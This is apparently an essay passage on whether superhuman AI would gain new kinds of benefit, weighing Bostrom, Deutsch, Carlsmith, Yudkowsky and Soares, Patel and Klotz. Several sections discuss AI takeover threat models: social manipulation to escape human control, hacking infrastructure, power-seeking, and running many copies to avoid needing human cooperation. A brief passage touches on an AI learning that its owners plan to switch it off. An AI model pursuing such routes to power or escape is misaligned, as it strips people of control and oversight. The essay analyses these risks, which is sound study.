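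AI systems might be able to share memories directly. If reading is what holds scientists back, this would make a large group of AIs much more productive than an equally large group of equally intelligent people. It would also take social learning far beyond what people can do, because an AI can pass on everything it has learned to a copy of itself. A surgeon's student also gains skills without having to work them out alone, but still has to learn them. The copy doesn't, which makes this one of the better candidates for a new kind of benefit.

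A quality superintelligence is harder to classify, because Bostrom explains it by comparing people with other animals, which doesn't tell us what it would do. He expects each form of superintelligence to be able to create the other two eventually. If so, their abilities would differ at first but end up the same.

Bostrom also lists six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, another summary from the reading group, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. The table matches each superpower with the closest benefit on the usual list.

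| Superpower | What an AI could use it for | Closest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | More of all the benefits |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals despite opposition | Judgement |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | Social benefit |
| Hacking | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure | Power |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance and space transport | Creative problem-solving |
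| Economic productivity | Earning money | Efficiency |

Only two of the six skills in the table fit mainly under efficiency or creative problem-solving. But Bostrom chose skills that would help an AI take control of the world, and a list of skills for running a hospital would look different. It's more telling that people already do everything in the table, though on a smaller scale. Either there are no new kinds of benefit, or Bostrom couldn't think of them because he is human.

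### What a chimpanzee could not have listed

Superhuman AI may bring kinds of benefits that people cannot foresee. If a chimpanzee could list what greater intelligence might bring, it might include getting more fruit, making better tools and winning more fights. It would not include writing or law, although both have changed human life more than any improvement in fruit picking. A list limited to efficiency and creative problem-solving could be just as incomplete for superhuman AI.

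The analogy is convincing about particular inventions but less so about kinds of benefit, because writing and law both fit the usual list. Writing improves efficiency by saving effort in remembering, and it extends social learning by letting people learn from the dead. Law brings a social benefit by helping strangers cooperate, and it gives some people power over others. If the chimpanzee's list had included getting along with others and learning from them, it would have covered law and writing without naming either.

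There is also reason to think the usual list of benefits leaves little out, as long as the agent's goals stay the same. An agent can serve a goal better by reaching the same result with fewer resources, finding new options, or choosing among known options and carrying them out better. It is hard to think of any other way. Social benefits, social learning and power mostly describe where these gains come from or how the agent uses them.

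But goals can change, which is the biggest omission from the chimpanzee's list. A person can enjoy a novel, care about justice or want to know how old the universe is. None of these helps a chimpanzee get what it already wants. Klotz mainly argues that intelligence may shorten a species' life, but accepts that it makes scientific understanding, art and moral reasoning possible, and that these may be valuable even if they don't help anyone survive. If a superhuman mind came to value things that people can't appreciate, that would be a benefit of a new kind. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that only someone who has experienced two pleasures can judge which is better. By that standard, people can't judge what such a mind would gain.

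### Deutsch's answer

The analogy assumes that a superhuman AI would be to people what people are to chimpanzees. The physicist David Deutsch denies this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He starts from the result in computer science that some computers are universal, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that any other computer can. An old laptop could run the same program as a supercomputer, although it might take centuries. Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation and that human brains are universal. He concludes that people could think anything an AI could, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can supply more of both.

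*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if people lack only speed or memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. To claim that they lack something no tool could supply is to claim that part of the world has no explanation people could ever grasp, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

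This last step is too quick, because an explanation that one kind of mind can grasp and another can't would not be supernatural. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't grasp it. Deutsch needs to show that people have passed a threshold beyond which they can understand any explanation, and the fact that brains are universal computers doesn't show this. One commenter argues against Deutsch with the philosopher John Searle's famous example of a person who knows no Mandarin but could answer questions in it by following a huge book of instructions, without understanding a word. Another commenter replies that Deutsch does not equate computing with explaining. That is a fair defence of Deutsch's consistency, but it means the result about computers doesn't support his claim about explaining.

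Speed matters too. A modern AI chip can carry out about 10¹⁵ simple steps in a second. A person working through them with a pencil, at one step a second, would need about 30 million years. Deutsch can answer that people will use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. They may, but they would have to rebuild their brains first, so for now only the AI would have this benefit.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude could become an informal test of Deutsch's view. It would fit his view if mathematicians can turn the proof into ideas they can explain to their students. If they still can't after decades of work with good tools, his view would look less likely, though he could always say they need more time.

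Even if Deutsch is right, the usual list of benefits may be incomplete. Archimedes had the same kind of brain as ours and could presumably have learned how a radio works, but he could not have predicted radio. Deutsch thinks that goals, like other ideas, are things thinkers invent and improve over time. A chess program always plays to win, but he argues that a thinking AI could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or could invent a new game. On his view, people and AI would both keep finding new things to value, and neither would gain a kind of benefit that the other could never share.

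Deutsch's account of human history also suggests that the benefits of intelligence can change without any change in brains. He argues that early humans used their creativity almost entirely to copy their elders, which took creativity because they had to guess what their elders were trying to do. Progress was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime, so natural selection can't have favoured creativity for the innovations it produced. Deutsch blames the slow progress on cultures that punished new ideas. He offers little direct evidence for this, and small, scattered populations could also explain the slow progress, although he thinks population has never been the most important factor. Whatever the cause, human intelligence later brought benefits that it had hardly brought before. What a superhuman AI gains from its intelligence may likewise depend on what its makers and surroundings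 allow.

### Control of the world

Power is the benefit that worries people most. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats intelligent agency as an extremely powerful means of controlling and changing the world. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help those plans.

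Nearly any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference. A system that fits Carlsmith's description and has the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to take control from people, even if it did not value control for its own sake. He estimated a roughly 5% chance that this would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

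Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they describe intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. They expect that an AI much better than people at both would take control, probably by means nobody had thought of. Yudkowsky has elsewhere compared such means to an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. People then could have studied the complete design without foreseeing that cold air would come out, because they did not know the physics behind it. The air conditioner is a creative solution by the definitions used here, and it is an alarming example because of the power that similar surprises might bring.

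In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence has to bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in the brain made humans dominant. Davis points out that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might have no more control over what happens to people than elephants have over what happens to mice, even though an elephant's brain weighs roughly 10,000 times as much as a mouse's.

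Davis's elephant example shows that a larger brain doesn't always bring more power. But human power depends heavily on accumulated culture, which elephants never began to build. An AI that has read most of what people have written would not have to start from nothing, so elephants are a poor guide to AI. The importance of culture also weakens Bostrom's case that intelligence itself made humans dominant.

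Patel, a podcast host, makes a different objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, it has little to do with power, since physicists don't run the world. Patel blames games such as Go and Diplomacy for the common idea that the cleverest player wins. He thinks authority and trust matter far more than cleverness, and that training an AI to write code gives it little of either.

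Patel also cites Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while the country that had many people like him built an empire. He therefore expects AI-run companies to outcompete others in the ordinary way, rather than one AI to outthink everybody.

Patel is right that intelligence and power differ, but his examples don't show that intelligence contributes little to power. Because power depends on several traits, the most powerful people would be only moderately clever even if more intelligence always helped. Patel also presents authority as an alternative to intelligence, but an AI could have both. If companies run by AI outcompete others, their owners will have good reason to let the AI control more money and make more decisions. The AI would then gain power without plotting to get it.

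A reply to Patel's essay points to a more basic difference between AI and people. A ruler needs soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom may refuse to obey, which is why authority and trust matter so much. An AI could run thousands of nearly identical copies of itself, which might share its goals and could do many of those jobs, so it would need much less cooperation from people. Power that hardly depends on anyone else's consent would be new in history, and it's the strongest reason to think superhuman AI could gain a different kind of benefit than intelligent people have.

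Copying has drawbacks, however. Deutsch notes that an AI that makes a running copy of itself has to share its possessions with the copy, including the hardware they both run on. Even identical copies can have opposing goals, for example if two companies each tell a copy of the same model to win the same contract.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority will almost certainly be right. If 1,001 identical copies see the same evidence and reason in the same way, they will all give the same answer, which will be right only 60% of the time. Many copies might therefore be very good at carrying out a plan but no better than a single copy at noticing that the plan is bad. Giving the copies different information or different training would reduce this problem, but might also make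 them less likely to agree on what to do.

It's also debatable how much of this power would come from intelligence. A less intelligent system with the same authority, money and number of copies might be as powerful. A thousand copies of a mediocre AI might outdo one brilliant AI, in which case the power would come mainly from the fact that software can be copied. But no company would entrust much to a system that kept failing, so an AI would need some intelligence to gain this power. The agents that gained access to computer systems in 2026 relied both on being capable enough to find a way in and on their large numbers.

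### Many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so it is a mistake to treat it, as we have so far, as something an AI could simply have more of. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which is more than most people could do, but nobody would call the squirrel more intelligent than a person. If no single scale ranks mice, people and machines, then "more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning unless we specify which abilities we are comparing.

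Which abilities are useful also depends on the problem. The measles vaccine has existed since 1963, but the World Health Organization estimates that measles killed more than 100,000 people in 2023, mostly unvaccinated young children. These deaths continued because of poverty, war, weak health services and distrust. An AI that could design a vaccine in an hour would not have prevented most of them. An AI that was better at organising deliveries or earning parents' trust might have helped, but one skilled in biology would not necessarily have either ability.

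In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. But they point out that people are still far ahead of chimpanzees, even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and that human intelligence put people on the moon despite its many weaknesses. They see no reason why these complications should stop AI's progress close to the human level.

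Both sides can be right. Suppose a project needs five abilities and succeeds only if all five are good enough. If each has a 60% chance of being good enough, the project succeeds about 8% of the time. An AI that is perfect at four of them and no better than before at the fifth would raise that to 60%, but only progress on the fifth could raise it further. So an AI can be far ahead of people overall while one weak ability limits how much people gain from it.

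Superhuman AI, as defined earlier, only has to be far ahead of people across most mental tasks, so Kelly's argument doesn't show that it is impossible or meaningless. But the definition leaves open which tasks those are, and nobody knows whether anything like the general factor would link an AI's abilities above the human level. Whether the two-benefit claim would hold for superhuman AI therefore depends on which abilities the system has. A system that was superhuman at mathematics and engineering would bring mostly new solutions and savings, while one that was superhuman at understanding people could bring mostly social benefits and power.

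### Danger to its owner

Klotz argues that general intelligence might harm an artificial species as it may harm ours. Klotz thinks that even a well-aligned AI, one whose goals match human values, would be dangerous, although most researchers who worry about AI worry about alignment. A mind that understands its surroundings well enough to change them greatly can also upset them in ways it can't predict. For example, the same knowledge of genes can be used to cure a disease or create one. Klotz concludes that the danger comes from a powerful, general ability to solve problems in an open-ended world, whether the problem-solver is a brain or a computer.

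Klotz adds that the danger can arrive quickly. By his figures, humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming but only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons, and AI might go through a similar change much faster. He also notes that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, as one would expect if intelligent species tend to destroy themselves. He calls this speculative, and the lack of signs has many other possible explanations, such as that intelligent life hardly ever evolves.

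One objection is that designers could give an AI the benefits of general intelligence without the risks. Klotz replies that nobody knows how to separate the two. But human history is the record of only one species, so it can't show that they are inseparable. Nuclear weapons, for example, threaten people largely because rival states built them to use against each other. If the danger comes from rivalry, AIs that could reliably cooperate might avoid it, while competing AIs might make it worse.

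Klotz's argument also depends on whether the ability to change the world grows faster than the ability to foresee the results. Intelligence includes both abilities, and a well-aligned AI that expected a technology to cause a disaster would presumably advise against it. The dangers that intelligence creates will destroy a civilisation in the long run only if it doesn't learn to reduce them fast enough. If the risk of self-destruction stays at 1% per century, a civilisation has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the chance is about 98%.

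Klotz thinks the most compelling objection is that intelligence can prevent extinction. He answers that no species has yet shown that it can, and that people seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to control them. His first claim is a little too strong. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Dimorphos didn't threaten the Earth, but no other species could have moved it. His second claim is harder to dismiss, because nobody has had a comparable success against engineered diseases.

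It is also unclear what extinction would mean for an AI. Engineers can store a model in many places and restart it years later, so it might survive a disaster that would wipe out an animal species. But it would still need chips, electricity and, at least for now, people to maintain them. Klotz concedes that the comparison between biological and artificial intelligence is imperfect, and argues that anyone who wants to build such systems should have to show that they would be safe. That requirement is reasonable even if general intelligence doesn't tend to destroy whoever has it.

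### Who would benefit

Natural selection favoured intelligence because it helped animals and their relatives, whereas companies build AI to help customers and shareholders. If an AI finds a faster method, its users save time and the AI gets its next task. The benefits to users therefore depend partly on what they think to ask for.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it were willing to obey. If chimpanzees could give people orders, they would probably ask for fruit. They would not ask for a vaccine against Ebola, which has killed large numbers of them, because they don't know that a vaccine is possible. People might similarly use a superhuman AI mostly to do familiar things faster. Efficiency would then be the main benefit, even if the AI could have provided many others. An AI that also suggested goals could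 offer more, but people would have to decide whether to trust suggestions they could not fully judge.

Whether the AI itself could benefit is a separate question. Oil is "good for" an engine only in the sense that it makes the engine work better for its owner, and nothing matters to the engine itself. If nothing matters to an AI either, it can understand a proof, win a contract or control a country without being any better off.

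Philosophers disagree about what it takes for things to go well or badly for a being. Some think that only feelings matter, so an AI would have to be conscious to benefit from anything. Others think it's enough to get what one wants, which might be possible without feelings. According to a third view, things such as knowledge and friendship are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. This view comes closest to making understanding a benefit for an AI, but most people who hold it would still want to know whether the AI can have a good life at all. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued that some existing AI systems could meet the conditions of several leading theories, but many other philosophers disagree.

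Deutsch distinguishes sharply between the AI programs of 2019 and a machine that can really think. He writes that giving Siri, Apple's voice assistant, humiliating tasks would be odd but would not harm it. But he thinks a thinking AI would be a person, with its own goals and the same rights as anyone else. In his view, building one that could not help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child who could not choose what to do in life. If he is right, any AI intelligent enough to gain new kinds of benefit would also be able to enjoy them. But he assumes that thinking, having goals and being conscious come together, as they seem to in people. Klotz treats intelligence and consciousness as distinct, and thinks a system might have one without the other.

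An AI that could benefit from its intelligence could also suffer because of it. It might understand, for example, that its owners planned to switch it off, or that it would never do anything except serve them. Klotz compares people who create such a system to parents, whose duty to their children goes beyond making them useful. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who in 2021 called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because it could cause an enormous amount of suffering. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that people should avoid building machines to which they would have moral obligations. If developers follow her advice and succeed, superhuman AI will benefit only people and perhaps other animals, and no one will experience the benefits that only the AI could have appreciated.
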